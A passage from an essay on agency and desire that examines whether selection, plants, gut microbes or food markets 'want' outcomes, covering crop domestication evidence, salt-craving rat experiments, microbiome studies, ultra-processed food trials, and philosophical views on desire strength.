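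The slow account relies partly on scars on cereal spikelets. A brittle ear that breaks apart by itself leaves a smooth scar on each spikelet, while threshing a tough ear leaves rough ones. Charred spikelets keep their scars for thousands of years, so archaeologists can count them. Rough scars gradually become more common, but Whitlam and colleagues report that tough-eared cereals don't dominate at sites across the Fertile Crescent until about 7500 to 6300 BCE. Many archaeologists think people there were already cultivating wild cereals before 8700 BCE.

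Peleg and colleagues object that one plant can produce both kinds of scar. Emmer has two versions of a gene called *Btr1*, on different chromosomes. If mutations disable both, the whole ear is tough, but if only one still works, the top of the ear is brittle and the bottom is tough. A sample of such plants would look like a mixture of wild and domestic wheat, in proportions that depend on the season. An early harvest would include both kinds of spikelet, while a late one would include mostly the tough ones still on the stalk. After a few days of extreme heat in April 2021, Peleg and colleagues saw large stands on Mount Gilboa with only half of each ear left.

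They also think these half-tough plants make deliberate domestication more plausible. A completely tough ear requires two rare mutations and is a severe handicap in the wild. A plant with one mutation can still scatter some of its seed, so its descendants may survive long enough for a forager to notice them.

This is a good reason to distrust any single count of scars. It is a weaker reason to doubt the long-term trend, because weather and harvest timing should raise the counts in some years and lower them in others, unless people steadily moved towards harvesting later. It also applies mainly to wheat. In barley, a mutation in either of two genes is enough to make the ear tough, though crosses between barleys can produce intermediate ears.

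The remains at el-Hemmeh in southern Jordan show why the pace of domestication is hard to measure. Whitlam and colleagues found no domestic-type scars on emmer from about 9400 to 8700 BCE, but a high proportion of the emmer from about 7500 to 7000 BCE had them. The change could have taken all of the roughly 1,200 years between those periods, or only a century.

Peleg and colleagues prefer to judge the pace of domestication from peas, lentils and other legumes. The seeds of wild legumes lie dormant, and experiments suggest that growing them isn't worthwhile without a mutant that sprouts promptly. So people must have had the mutant before they began serious cultivation. Peleg and colleagues infer from this that cereals probably changed quickly too, but the inference is weak because it depends on dormancy, which is especially strong in legumes.

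We can infer little about intention from the speed of domestication. In the 1990s, Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies concluded from experiments with wild einkorn, another early wheat, that primitive cultivation could have domesticated it in 20 to 200 years. If late harvesting and resowing can do this on their own, rapid change doesn't show that anyone planned it. Slow change is also compatible with planning, since farmers might have tried for generations to keep their tough-eared wheat and lost some of their progress whenever a bad year forced them to fetch more seed from the wild.

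### Larger seeds on plants grown for their leaves and roots

Domestic cereals also have larger grains than wild ones. Farmers may have chosen the larger grains because people eat them. Kluyver, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Unconscious selection drove seed enlargement in vegetable crops*, tested this idea on crops whose seeds people don't eat. A carrot grower may want bigger carrots, but bigger carrot seeds don't give people more to eat.

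The researchers compared landraces, traditional local varieties that modern breeders haven't worked on intensively, with the crops' closest wild relatives. The vegetables were beet, carrot, lettuce and parsnip, which are grown from seed, and potato, sweet potato and cassava, which are grown from tubers or cuttings. For comparison, they included ten cereals and nine pulses, such as beans, peas and lentils. Most of the seed weights came from seed banks, and the researchers weighed more seeds where those data ran short. What people call a beet seed is a woody capsule containing one or two seeds, so they soaked the capsules for half an hour and cut the seeds out.

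The landrace seeds were larger in all seven vegetables, by between 20% and 2.5 times. The difference was statistically significant in five of them, the exceptions being beet and parsnip. If domestication had no effect on seed size, each vegetable would be as likely to have smaller seeds as larger ones, and the chance of all seven having larger seeds would be

(1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.008

The increase in grain crops ranged from 14% to 15.2 times, which covers the whole range for vegetables. Overall, though, the increase was significantly greater in grain crops than in vegetables.

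So seeds can grow larger under cultivation when nobody wants larger seeds to eat. For the tuber crops, we can also rule out that farmers chose large seeds to sow, since they rarely or never sow these crops' seeds deliberately. We can't rule this out for carrots and lettuces, because growers may have found large seeds easier to handle or thought they looked healthier. Carrots in Europe and lettuces in Egypt may also have been grown for their seeds thousands of years ago, although Kluyver and colleagues consider this a negligible part of their history.

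Potato seeds might have grown larger in two ways without anyone choosing larger ones. First, potato plants sometimes come up from seed by themselves, and farmers may later replant their tubers. Large seeds sprout faster and produce stronger seedlings, which helps them compete with surrounding plants that can draw on whole tubers. Second, seed size may have increased along with tuber yield, because potato plants with genes for a higher yield also tend to have heavier seeds. In cassava, each capsule always holds three seeds, so a bigger, better-fed plant can't put more seeds in each capsule and may make heavier ones instead.

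If the second explanation is right, the farmers wanted bigger tubers and got bigger seeds as a side effect. Their want helped cause the increase in seed size, even though it was not about seeds.

We can't tell from the study how much of the change in wheat or lentils came from unconscious selection. The greater increase in grain crops may have come from farmers deliberately choosing large grain, or from the way people harvested and processed it. Annual sowing also allows selection among seedlings to happen much more often than it does in a potato field.

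Biologists had an older explanation for large grain that didn't involve choice. Farmers bury seeds deeper than they would lie in the wild, and a large seed has more food to get its seedling to the surface. Jones and colleagues report a test of this on eight pulse crops. Heavier seeds were better at emerging from deep soil in five of them, but wild and domestic plants differed significantly in only two, so deep burial probably isn't the general cause.

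They also asked why people domesticated some wild grasses and not others. In experiments, the ancestors of three cereals did not yield more than 18 other wild grasses from the region, so early growers may not have picked species for their yield. But the cereal ancestors sprouted faster and had larger seedlings, which would have helped them in the rich, disturbed soil around a settlement. People may have gathered and sown many grasses, and some of the selection may have happened as some seedlings shaded out others.

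### Larger barley without selection

Some large grains may not be the result of selection. Whitlam and colleagues measured 228 barley grains from el-Hemmeh and Sharara, a settlement 25 kilometres away. The earlier grains at el-Hemmeh were already almost as large as the later ones, with an average breadth of 2.40 mm against 2.47 mm, yet the earlier barley still had wild, brittle ears.

To find out why, the researchers analysed the carbon in individual grains. A cereal plant that is well watered while its grain is filling takes up relatively less of the heavier isotope, carbon-13. The larger grains had generally grown in moister conditions. This is developmental plasticity, in which the same genes produce different results in different surroundings. If a barley plant makes large grains because it grows in damp ground, its offspring will make large grains only if they grow in damp ground too.

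The weeds mixed in with the grain at these two sites suggest that nobody was tilling the soil every year, although archaeologists had often taken large grains at such early sites as a sign that selection under tillage was under way. So we can't safely infer from larger grain that a process favoured it, or that a person wanted it.

Water accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in grain size at el-Hemmeh. The barley at Sharara grew in wetter conditions than the early barley at el-Hemmeh but had smaller grains, so the two populations probably differed genetically. Whitlam and colleagues leave open the possibility that people deliberately used damper ground, although the carbon values seem to rule out much irrigation.

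They propose that better growing conditions came first and made the barley more attractive, so people took more trouble over it. That care favoured tough ears, and selection for genetically larger grain came last. This order is plausible, but the evidence from two sites supports the earlier steps better than the later ones. Plasticity also can't easily explain the vegetable seeds, because nearly all of them came from plants that researchers grew side by side in similar conditions.

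### A weed that came to resemble rice

In weeds, the same kind of process that gave crops tough ears and large grains has produced the opposite of what farmers wanted. So although these crop traits are good for farmers, we can't infer from this that the farmers' wishes guided the change, even unintentionally.

Barnyard grass competes with rice and reduces its yields worldwide by an estimated 35%, according to *Echinochloa crus-galli genome analysis provides insight into its adaptation and invasiveness* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2017). On dry farmland it usually sprawls, with loose leaves and red or purple stem bases. In the paddies of the Yangtze basin it often stands upright, with compact leaves and green stem bases, so farmers have trouble telling its seedlings from rice. Longjiang Fan and his colleagues sequenced the genomes of 328 samples of the grass, according to Zhejiang University's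 *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019). The rice-like plants had split off from the others about a thousand years ago and had less genetic diversity, as we would expect if only a small part of the original population had left descendants.

Over hundreds of generations, much of the barnyard grass in rice paddies has come to look like rice, probably because of weeding. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* quotes Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, as saying that farmers who weed by hand easily detect and remove "any weeds that stick out". A farmer who notices a red stem pulls it up, while the green one next to it survives and sets seed. The change began around the time of the Song dynasty, when the population was growing rapidly and farmers may have weeded more intensively to get more rice.

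The rice-like form has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States. Olsen suspects this is because American farmers use machines, so weeds that look like rice gain little. In *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, a member of the Chinese team wonders whether herbicides are now causing the weed to lose its resemblance to rice. If so, this would be further evidence that the resemblance lasts only as long as something keeps removing the plants that lack it.

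In this case, selection had the kind of chooser that some people say it needs. The farmers looked at the plants one by one and deliberately chose which to remove. Each decision usually did what they wanted, because the weed they pulled up was gone. But together their decisions produced a weed that they could no longer find. So selection by conscious choosers may produce something that none of them wanted.

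Selection can happen without anyone looking at the plants. Farmers separate weed seeds from grain mechanically after the harvest, which favours weeds whose seeds go through with the crop's, as Why Evolution Is True's *heavy human harvesting of a valuable medicinal plant leads to evolution* (2020) explains. The same article says that ivory hunters, who want large tusks, have left behind elephants with small tusks or none in some populations.

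Sometimes an unwanted plant becomes a crop. The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that rye and oats began as weeds in wheat fields. On his account, which Williams (2020) describes in *Genomics Reveals How Humans Can Inadvertently Drive Plant Mimicry*, farmers trying to get rid of the weeds missed the plants that resembled wheat, and farmers eventually grew them on purpose. Biologists call this kind of mimicry Vavilovian.

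### Whether wheat domesticated people

Some popular writers attribute the wanting to the plants rather than to people. Pollan (2001), in *The Botany of Desire*, says that domestication takes two parties and that many species "have elected to sit it out". Dr Pat Reads' *The Botany of Desire by Michael Pollan* (2015) quotes his suggestion that it makes just as much sense to see domestication as something that certain plants and animals "have done to us, a clever evolutionary strategy".

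Yuval Noah Harari goes further in *Sapiens*, writing that wheat "didn't like rocks", so people broke their backs clearing fields (quoted in OnFiction's *harari sapiens*, 2020). He concludes that wheat "domesticated us", not the other way round. In another passage, which Bread, Cakes and Ale reproduces, he says wheat spread by "manipulating" people and now covers about 2.25 million square kilometres, almost ten times the area of Britain.

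Harari is right that wheat has spread enormously and that farming it is hard work, but both can be true even if wheat wants nothing. A species that people failed to domesticate didn't "elect" to stay out, because it could never have changed the outcome by deciding differently. Tough ears spread in wheat because they did well in each harvest. They would be a strange strategy for a lineage pursuing its own survival, since they leave the plant dependent on people to thresh and sow it.

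The genes did not plan these traits either. The mutations that make a wheat ear tough disable *Btr1*. Such mutations also arose in wild stands, where they tended to disappear. When people began to carry the grain to new ground, they carried copies of the disabled gene with it, but the gene's effect on the plant was the same as it had been in the wild.

The case for agency is somewhat stronger for an individual plant. Barley grows larger grains in damp soil, and Sultan and her colleagues would presumably count this response as agency. But the plant is responding to water, and would do the same if there were no people nearby. Jones and colleagues also say that plants, while not conscious, "have agency" in the sense that their response to what people do can affect what people do next. A river that changes course after someone builds a dam would have agency in this sense too, so agency of this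 kind doesn't support the idea that wheat wanted anything.

Selection made rice more useful to farmers and barnyard grass harder for them to remove, sometimes in the same paddy. Saying that selection wanted both results only restates that they happened.

Wheat domesticated people in the same sense that people domesticated wheat only if growing it changed which people had children, and their descendants inherited different traits as a result. This may have happened to some extent. But clearing rocks and working longer hours are changes in behaviour, which people can learn from their parents or take up because they are hungry. Jones and colleagues mention a "trap" that could have bound people to their fields without anyone intending it. Higher yields may have drawn them into ever more work processing the crop and keeping the soil fertile.

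The people wanted food, seed for next year and fewer weeds, which is why they cut, stored, sowed and pulled up plants. Whether they also wanted a new kind of plant depends on the case. Rice farmers didn't want weeds that looked more like rice, and potato growers had little reason to care about the size of potato seeds. For tough-eared wheat, the evidence is inconclusive. Jones and colleagues recommend asking how much intended and unintended selection each contributed, and suspect that intention mattered more in the later stages, once the benefits of domestic crops were obvious.

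In *The Way We Live Now*, Pollan writes that from a plant's point of view there isn't much difference between a human being and a bumblebee. This comparison is better than describing domestication as a clever strategy. A bumblebee wants only food, like a thrush eating a cherry, but it also moves pollen. Early farmers may have changed wheat in much the same way, while seeking only food. Unlike the bee, though, they could notice that one field had better ears than another and start saving its grain on purpose.

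## Whose want is a food craving?

A woman who craves chocolate wants something in almost every sense of the word. She feels the craving, goes to a shop because of it, and looks for another shop if that one is shut. People often attribute such cravings to something other than the person who has them. Selection gave her a taste for sugar, her body may be short of energy, bacteria in her gut live on what she eats, and the shop stocks the bars that sold well last year. Any of these could help explain the craving without itself wanting the chocolate.

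### A taste for sugar and its history

Yudkowsky, in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), separates the cause of a taste bud from its structure and its consequences. The cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. The structure is a molecular sensor connected to brain circuits that make a person want more foods like the one she has just eaten. The consequences depend on her surroundings. When food was scarce, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the calories they needed. Where chocolate is cheap, the same liking may make her gain weight and, Yudkowsky suggests, reproduce less successfully.

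He compares the taste bud with a screwdriver. The screwdriver's designer imagined it turning screws, but a murderer can use it as a weapon and a child can use it as a chisel. The designer's intention isn't in the metal. A taste bud didn't even have a designer. "Evolution did it" is short for thousands of generations of eating and breeding, and only the structure they produced is in the woman's mouth and brain today.

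The essay's title comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". They meant that organisms carry out responses built by past selection and don't work out what would leave the most descendants now. Yudkowsky says that a person who set out to spread his genes would never eat a cookie unless he was starving. *Adaptation Executors*, an entry on LessWrong, adds that if taste buds adjusted to whatever was best for fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients might start to find lettuce delicious.

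Biologists can call the sweet tooth an adaptation even if it now does harm, because the term describes a trait's history and design, as Symons (1990) explains in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*.

Like hunger, the craving is the woman's own, even though selection produced it. She can want chocolate without wanting descendants. Someone who says that evolution wants her to eat the chocolate is treating the cause of her want as a second want.

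### "Wanting" and "liking"

Wanting chocolate is also different from enjoying it. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reviewed research on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. They proposed that dopamine gives rewards "incentive salience", which makes the sight or smell of food hard to ignore and draws an animal towards it. They call this process "wanting". They concluded that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure, which they call "liking", although many people think of it as the brain's pleasure chemical.

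In *Evolving Concepts*, Berridge (2018) uses the quotation marks to separate these core processes from conscious feelings, which often accompany them but don't have to. So a rat can "want" food whether or not it feels a craving. This kind of want is an inner state that steers behaviour. A dieter can also "want" a cake while sincerely wishing to leave it alone.

"Wanting" depends on a cue and the state of the body. The psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for food takes on some of the food's attraction. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that the cue's power varies with the animal's present needs. The smell of a bakery strongly attracts a hungry man but may hardly affect him after lunch.

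### Rats that suddenly sought salt

An experiment on salt shows how quickly a change in the body can create a craving. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013; Mike Robinson, not Terry) trained 12 rats to associate a metal lever with a very unpleasant taste. When the lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

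The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimicked a severe sodium shortage. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt, so these rats had never been short of sodium before.

The next day, the researchers presented the salt lever without delivering any salt. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no more interest in the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Near the end of the salt lever's appearances, most of them also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when something tastes good.

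They tasted the salt water again only afterward, and this time they mostly reacted as if they liked it. In a test days later, after their sodium had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever.

The usual view had been that a cue's attraction comes from past rewards. On that view the rats should have kept away from the lever until they had found out that salt now tasted good. Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a model that Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) set out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out a term for later rewards, the lever's attraction is

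V = r + log κ

where *r* is the value the rat has learned and κ (kappa) represents the present state of its brain and body. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the lever is as unattractive as experience has made it. Suppose that *r* is −2 and that the sodium shortage raises κ to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so V becomes +1 and the rat approaches. Merely multiplying −2 by a larger κ would have made the lever more repulsive. But κ must be specific to salt here, because the sugar lever became no more attractive.

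The rats' craving had several causes. Selection had presumably given them the capacity to crave salt when they need it, since they hadn't learned it. Training had taught them which lever went with salt, and the injections created the need. But selection had stopped shaping these rats' design before they were born, and only the rats went to the lever.

Other experiments suggest that the craving has limits. Rats newly hungry for salt failed to perform actions that would get them salt until they tasted it again and found that they liked it. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the difference depends on a distinctive cue, like the lever, which can itself become attractive. So the rats that had the lever may have felt drawn to it without having any plan to get salt.

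### The body's needs

The salt experiments make it plausible that a craving belongs to the body. In the 1930s, Curt Richter removed the adrenal glands of rats, which makes them lose too much sodium and usually kills them. When he offered them salt solution, they drank much more of it than before, and many survived. Their appetite served a bodily need that they couldn't have known about.

Researchers have since found signs of this need in the brain. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons when the animals had enough sodium. After the rats lost sodium, the same taste produced bursts of activity larger than those the researchers had seen with sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models salt appetite as a drive that grows as the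 body moves away from balance. This is much like the thermostat in an earlier section, since hormones signal the shortage, the rat seeks salt, and the shortage shrinks.

If wanting is steering, then the rat's body wants sodium. But the sensors, the brain and the legs that carry the rat to the salt are all parts of the rat, so "the body wants salt" and "the rat wants salt" attribute the want to the same animal. The two descriptions differ more for a person, who can long for crisps while knowing nothing about her sodium level. Her craving for crisps is also distinct from a shortage of sodium, since she can have either without the other.

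Experience can also change salt appetite, which Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) call an innate instinct. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, they found that a single day of drinking salt water changed rats' later preference for it.

Salt is a favourable case for the idea that cravings express needs. Alcock, Maley and Aktipis (2014), in *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?*, point out that people crave food in times of plenty, that they often crave foods that wouldn't correct the supposed shortage, and that fasting tends to reduce cravings. These are good reasons to doubt that the woman craves chocolate because she lacks some nutrient in it.

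They are weaker reasons to doubt that selection for surviving past shortages shaped her appetite. Alcock and colleagues also object to this explanation, arguing that early humans had no chocolate. But chocolate is full of sugar and fat, and Yudkowsky's account requires only a sensor that responds to these in any food.

### Whether gut microbes manipulate what we eat

Alcock and colleagues prefer another candidate, the microbes in the human gut. Different microbes grow best on different foods. *Prevotella* bacteria, for example, do well on carbohydrates, and some people in Japan carry microbes that specialise in digesting seaweed. A microbe that made its host eat more of the right food might therefore leave more descendants. Alcock and colleagues propose that microbes do this by causing cravings or by making us feel bad until we eat what benefits them. The microbes might act through the vagus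 nerve, which connects the gut to the brain, through hormones, or by changing our taste receptors.

Much of the evidence they give is indirect. People who desire chocolate have different microbial products in their urine from people who are indifferent to it, even when both groups eat the same diet. This could mean that microbes cause the desire, but people who love chocolate have probably eaten more of it over the years, which could have changed their microbes. Mice raised without microbes eat more sweet food and have more sweet receptors in their guts than ordinary mice. That shows microbes can affect taste, but here they seem to make mice less keen on sugar.

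The hypothesis is testable. Suppose researchers raise animals on one simple food. If microbes cause cravings, the animals should come to prefer that food, because the microbes that thrive on it will have multiplied. If nutrient shortages cause cravings, the animals should prefer new foods that contain whatever their diet lacked.

Trevelline and Kohl (2022), in *The gut microbiome influences host diet selection behavior*, tested whether microbes can affect food choice at all. They took 30 male mice that had grown up without microbes and gave each one the gut contents of a different wild rodent. Ten received microbes from grasshopper mice, which eat mostly insects and other animals, ten from white-footed mice, which eat a mixed diet, and ten from montane voles, which eat plants. (The researchers later excluded one mouse that seemed to have been injured.)

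After a week on the same food, the mice could choose for 11 days between two powders with equal calories. One had 0.27 grams of protein for each gram of carbohydrate, and the other had 0.71. The powders looked alike, and the researchers swapped their positions every day. Mice with vole microbes ate less carbohydrate than the others, a difference that became clearest after about a week. In *Do the microbes in your gut influence what foods you like?*, Kevin Kohl told Live Science that he had expected the mice with carnivore microbes to choose the high-protein food, but they didn't.

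The most likely explanation involves tryptophan, an amino acid that the brain uses to make serotonin. Before the mice could choose their food, those with vole microbes had more tryptophan in their blood than the others, even though all had eaten the same diet. Mice with more tryptophan later ate less carbohydrate, and in earlier experiments, injecting serotonin into rats' brains also made them eat less of it. The link with tryptophan is still a correlation, because nobody changed tryptophan alone. The vole microbes also colonised the mice less successfully than the other donors' microbes did, and the experiment used only one donor species for each type of diet.

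Trevelline and Kohl suggest their result supports the manipulation hypothesis, because gut microbes in plant-eaters are short of nitrogen, which protein contains. But the mice with vole microbes ate less carbohydrate than the other mice and about the same amount of protein, so it isn't clear that their microbes gained anything.

### By-products and competing bacteria

Johnson and the biologist Kevin Foster developed an objection to the manipulation hypothesis, which Johnson sets out in *Relationship between the gut microbiome and behaviour* (2018). A bacterium that makes a chemical to influence its host uses its own resources to do so, but its competitors share the benefit. If the chemical makes the woman eat more chocolate, every strain that feeds on chocolate can grow, including those that don't make the chemical.

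Suppose two strains live on the same food and start out equally common. One spends resources on a craving chemical and so leaves 1% fewer descendants per generation. After *t* generations, the ratio of its numbers to the other strain's is 0.99 to the power *t*. It is half as common as the other strain after about 69 generations and a hundredth as common after about 460. It declines even if it makes the woman crave more chocolate.

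Johnson says manipulation could still evolve if the chemical took almost no resources to make, or if the microbe had few competitors. A fungus that makes ants climb and bite into vegetation grows to a large mass inside each ant. In the human gut, by contrast, even the most abundant species make up only a few per cent of the microbes, as Johnson writes in The Scientist's *Microbial Mind Control*. One possible exception is a type of *Salmonella* that seems to stop its host from losing its appetite during an infection. The bacterium stays in the host only briefly, so non-manipulating mutants have little time to replace it.

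Johnson thinks most effects of gut microbes on behaviour are by-products. Microbes release chemicals as they grow and compete, and some of these happen to affect the brain. Hosts may also have evolved to rely on them. The tryptophan in the mice fits this explanation well. Bacteria make tryptophan for their own use, and some of it may reach the blood and change what the mouse eats, even if no bacterium ever benefited from the mouse's choice.

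The objection is about how the effects evolved, so they could still be large. In *Selection and transmission of the gut microbiome alone can shift mammalian behavior*, Suzuki, Akbuğa-Schön and colleagues (2025) passed microbes through four rounds of mice, each time taking the microbes from the two least active animals in a group. The recipients were not descended from the donors, so only the microbes carried over. By the third round, mice in this line were less active than at the start, although the drop appeared only after the researchers corrected for body weight and differences between batches. Giving mice *Lactobacillus*, or a chemical it produces, also made them less active.

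The researchers selected whole communities of microbes by how their hosts behaved. This avoids competition between strains, so the experiment is a poor guide to what happens inside one gut. It also leaves the microbes without a want of their own, since only the researchers wanted less active mice.

Even if some microbe did evolve to cause chocolate cravings, the woman would still be the one who craved chocolate. The microbe would have helped cause her want and would benefit from it, much as the liver fluke benefits when an infected ant climbs a blade of grass. Influence can also run the other way, from diet to appetite. In a preprint on industrial-style diets, Liow et al. (2025) report that polyunsaturated fats increased appetite through a breakdown product of serotonin associated with gut microbes.

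### Foods that survive by selling

Sales can select foods in shops much as clicks selected the headlines on the imaginary website. If a company drops its worst-selling crisps each year and replaces them with slightly altered versions of its best sellers, its crisps may become much harder to resist, even if nobody at the company knows why.

Such food may be designed to make us overeat when a company tests recipes for that purpose, but selection by sales could have the same result without anyone aiming for it. Each shopper buys the crisps she wants, and together these purchases lead shops to stock crisps that many shoppers wish they could resist. Similarly, rice farmers weeded out the barnyard grass they could recognise, which left them with grass they couldn't tell from rice.

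A 2019 trial led by Kevin Hall at the US National Institutes of Health compared how much people ate on ultra-processed and less processed diets. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for 28 days and ate each diet for two weeks, in random order. According to *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, they ate alone and received twice as much food as they were expected to need. The meals offered on the two diets matched in calories, sugar, fat, fibre and sodium.

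*Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that people ate about 508 more calories (kcal) a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. Nearly all of the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed.

People can eat more of a food without craving it more. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* suggests that energy density and eating speed may explain much of why people ate more on the ultra-processed diet. Someone who can swallow soft food quickly may take in more calories before feeling full, without any stronger desire for the meal. So although people rated the two diets as equally pleasant, as *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* notes, their eating more doesn't show that the ultra-processed food made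 them "want" more without "liking" it more.

If something other than pleasantness makes people eat more, a company that relied on taste ratings might not notice it. Foods with that property could still sell better, since people who finish a packet faster may buy the next one sooner. Hall's trial doesn't show that this happened, because it compared diets, not the histories of products. Crisps may also stay on the market because they are cheap, keep well or are well advertised.

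In the 2025 UPDATE trial, 55 people who were overweight or obese ate a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each. Both diets followed British nutritional guidelines. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a 2026 review, reports that people lost weight on both, about 2% on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten*, another 2026 review, warns against predicting long-term weight from Hall's short trial.

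*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a 2025 reanalysis of Hall's data, credits people with "nutritional intelligence", an ability to choose foods that meet their needs. If this is right, what people ate in Hall's trial depended partly on their own appetite, which was somewhat sensitive to nutrition, and the kind of food on offer affected how well that appetite worked.

The crisps still have no wants, so the craving isn't theirs. Like the pie in the fridge, they do nothing when someone walks past. The managers may want higher sales and the shopper may want crisps, and together these wants can produce a very tempting product.

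### What appetite-reducing drugs change

Drugs such as semaglutide imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and that reduces appetite. People who take them usually eat less, and many report weaker cravings. When they stop, their appetite usually returns.

Suppose the woman who craves chocolate starts taking one of these drugs, and a few months later she walks past the shop without much interest. The drug has changed the state of her body and brain, but not her genes, the fruit her ancestors ate, or the chocolate bar's recipe and sales history. So the history of selection can explain why she is able to crave chocolate, and even why she responds to the drug, but it doesn't determine how strong her craving is today.

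Her own craving helps us predict whether she will eat the chocolate, and the drug weakens that craving. Even if evolution still wants her to eat it and the drug merely gets in the way, evolution's want would be just as strong whether she ate three bars a day or none, so knowing about it wouldn't help us predict what she will do. The injections that made rats seek salt had the opposite effect to the drug. They created a craving overnight, also without changing the animals' evolutionary history.

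The drugs don't show whether microbes contribute to cravings, because microbes may act through the same hormone. The 2026 review *Dysregulated eating behaviour and microbiota-based interventions targeting eating disorders and food addiction* describes proteins from the gut bacterium *E. coli* that stimulate GLP-1 production and suppress appetite. A microbe that affects hunger this way is another influence on the eater's body, like the drugs.

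A craving can also weaken without drugs. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay reported chewing M&Ms and spitting them out for 15 minutes a day. After three days he didn't much like chocolate, and he took more than a year to start eating it again. He thought the pleasure of chocolate must depend partly on digesting it, while another reader suspected that spitting out food makes it disgusting. One anecdote isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but under either one, he lost his taste for chocolate without any change in the evolutionary history behind it.

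People usually take appetite-reducing drugs because they want to eat less. If a woman went out in the rain to buy chocolate, the craving was hers, even if she later took a drug to get rid of it. She wanted the chocolate and also wanted to stop wanting it, and people often have wants that conflict. Wanting to be rid of the craving doesn't show that it belonged to evolution, her microbes or the makers of the chocolate.

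## Whether stronger wants have larger effects

A woman who goes out in the rain for chocolate probably wants it more than someone who buys a bar only because she is already at the till. Whether the stronger want also had the larger effect depends on what "stronger" and "effect" mean. "Stronger" could refer to felt intensity or to motivational strength, and "effect" could refer to her walk in the rain or to whatever changed once she had the chocolate.

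### Strength as felt intensity

Many people would say that a strong want is one that feels strong. If they are right, a want's strength doesn't depend on its effects, because a feeling can be just as strong when it has no effect. A prisoner may long to see the sea as intensely as a woman who takes a train there.

This view fits hunger, thirst and lust well. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, the philosopher Federico Burdman grants that a sense of urgency is among the first things that come to mind when we think of strong desires. The view also explains why the strength of a want matters, since an intense longing is usually worse to leave unsatisfied than a faint one.

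In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed in *Of the causes of the violent passions* that passions don't influence the will in proportion to their violence, meaning the disorder they cause in us. Once a passion has become a settled principle of action, it usually produces no "sensible agitation", because nothing in the person resists it any more. A man who has saved for his children's education for 20 years may feel nothing when he makes the monthly payment. His fury at a driver who cuts in front of him is far more violent, but he has forgotten it by the evening.

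Hume's observation supports the claim that how intensely a passion is felt can differ from how much it influences conduct. He uses "strong" to mean something closer to a passion's power to direct what someone does, not the intensity of the feeling. He says that we must distinguish a calm passion from a weak one and a violent passion from a strong one, so the father's wish to educate his children is both calm and strong. People who think that strength is felt intensity can accept his observation, but they have to reject his conclusion about strength.

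Hume also says that if we want to push a man into doing something, we will usually do better to work on his violent passions than on his calm ones. We can do this by changing his situation, because the same good causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is far off. Obstacles, uncertainty and prohibition also make a passion more violent. Hume quotes with approval La Rochefoucauld's remark that absence destroys weak passions and increases strong ones, as the wind puts out a candle but fans a fire.

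Feelings probably don't measure how much someone wants something, because they change easily with what the person expects. Burdman mentions a 1998 study in which smokers reported stronger cravings when they expected to be able to smoke soon. He thinks this difference reflects their expectations, not how much they wanted a cigarette. His other example is his wish to see his daughter again, one of his strongest. While he is confident that he will see her, the wish stays in the background and he gets on with his work, but he would be desperate if he came to think he might never see her again.

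The strength of his wish might instead be how he would feel if he lost her. That is a better view, but it no longer identifies strength with a feeling he actually has. It also has trouble with another of Burdman's cases, a depressed friend who still wants you to do well at work but can't feel any joy when you are promoted. And some wants may not feel like anything. A man who crosses the road to buy groceries wants to get to the other side, but he would struggle to say what that want feels like.

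These cases make felt intensity a poor general measure of a want's strength. It may still be the right measure when the question is how much a person suffers from going without what they want.

### Strength as power over action

According to *On Strength of Desires* (2026), a conference abstract, the orthodox view among philosophers is that a want's strength is its power over action. Burdman adopts a version from Alfred Mele, in which a want is strong, roughly, to the extent that it helps to cause an attempt to satisfy it.

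Researchers often measure motivation in animals on this principle. They let a rat earn food by pressing a lever, raise the number of presses it must make for each pellet, and note when it gives up. Suppose that a rat stops at 50 presses for plain food and at 200 for sugar. We can then say that it was more strongly motivated to get the sugar, without knowing what it felt. (The stopping point also depends on how tired the rat is and how stiff the lever is, so these have to stay the same for a fair comparison.)

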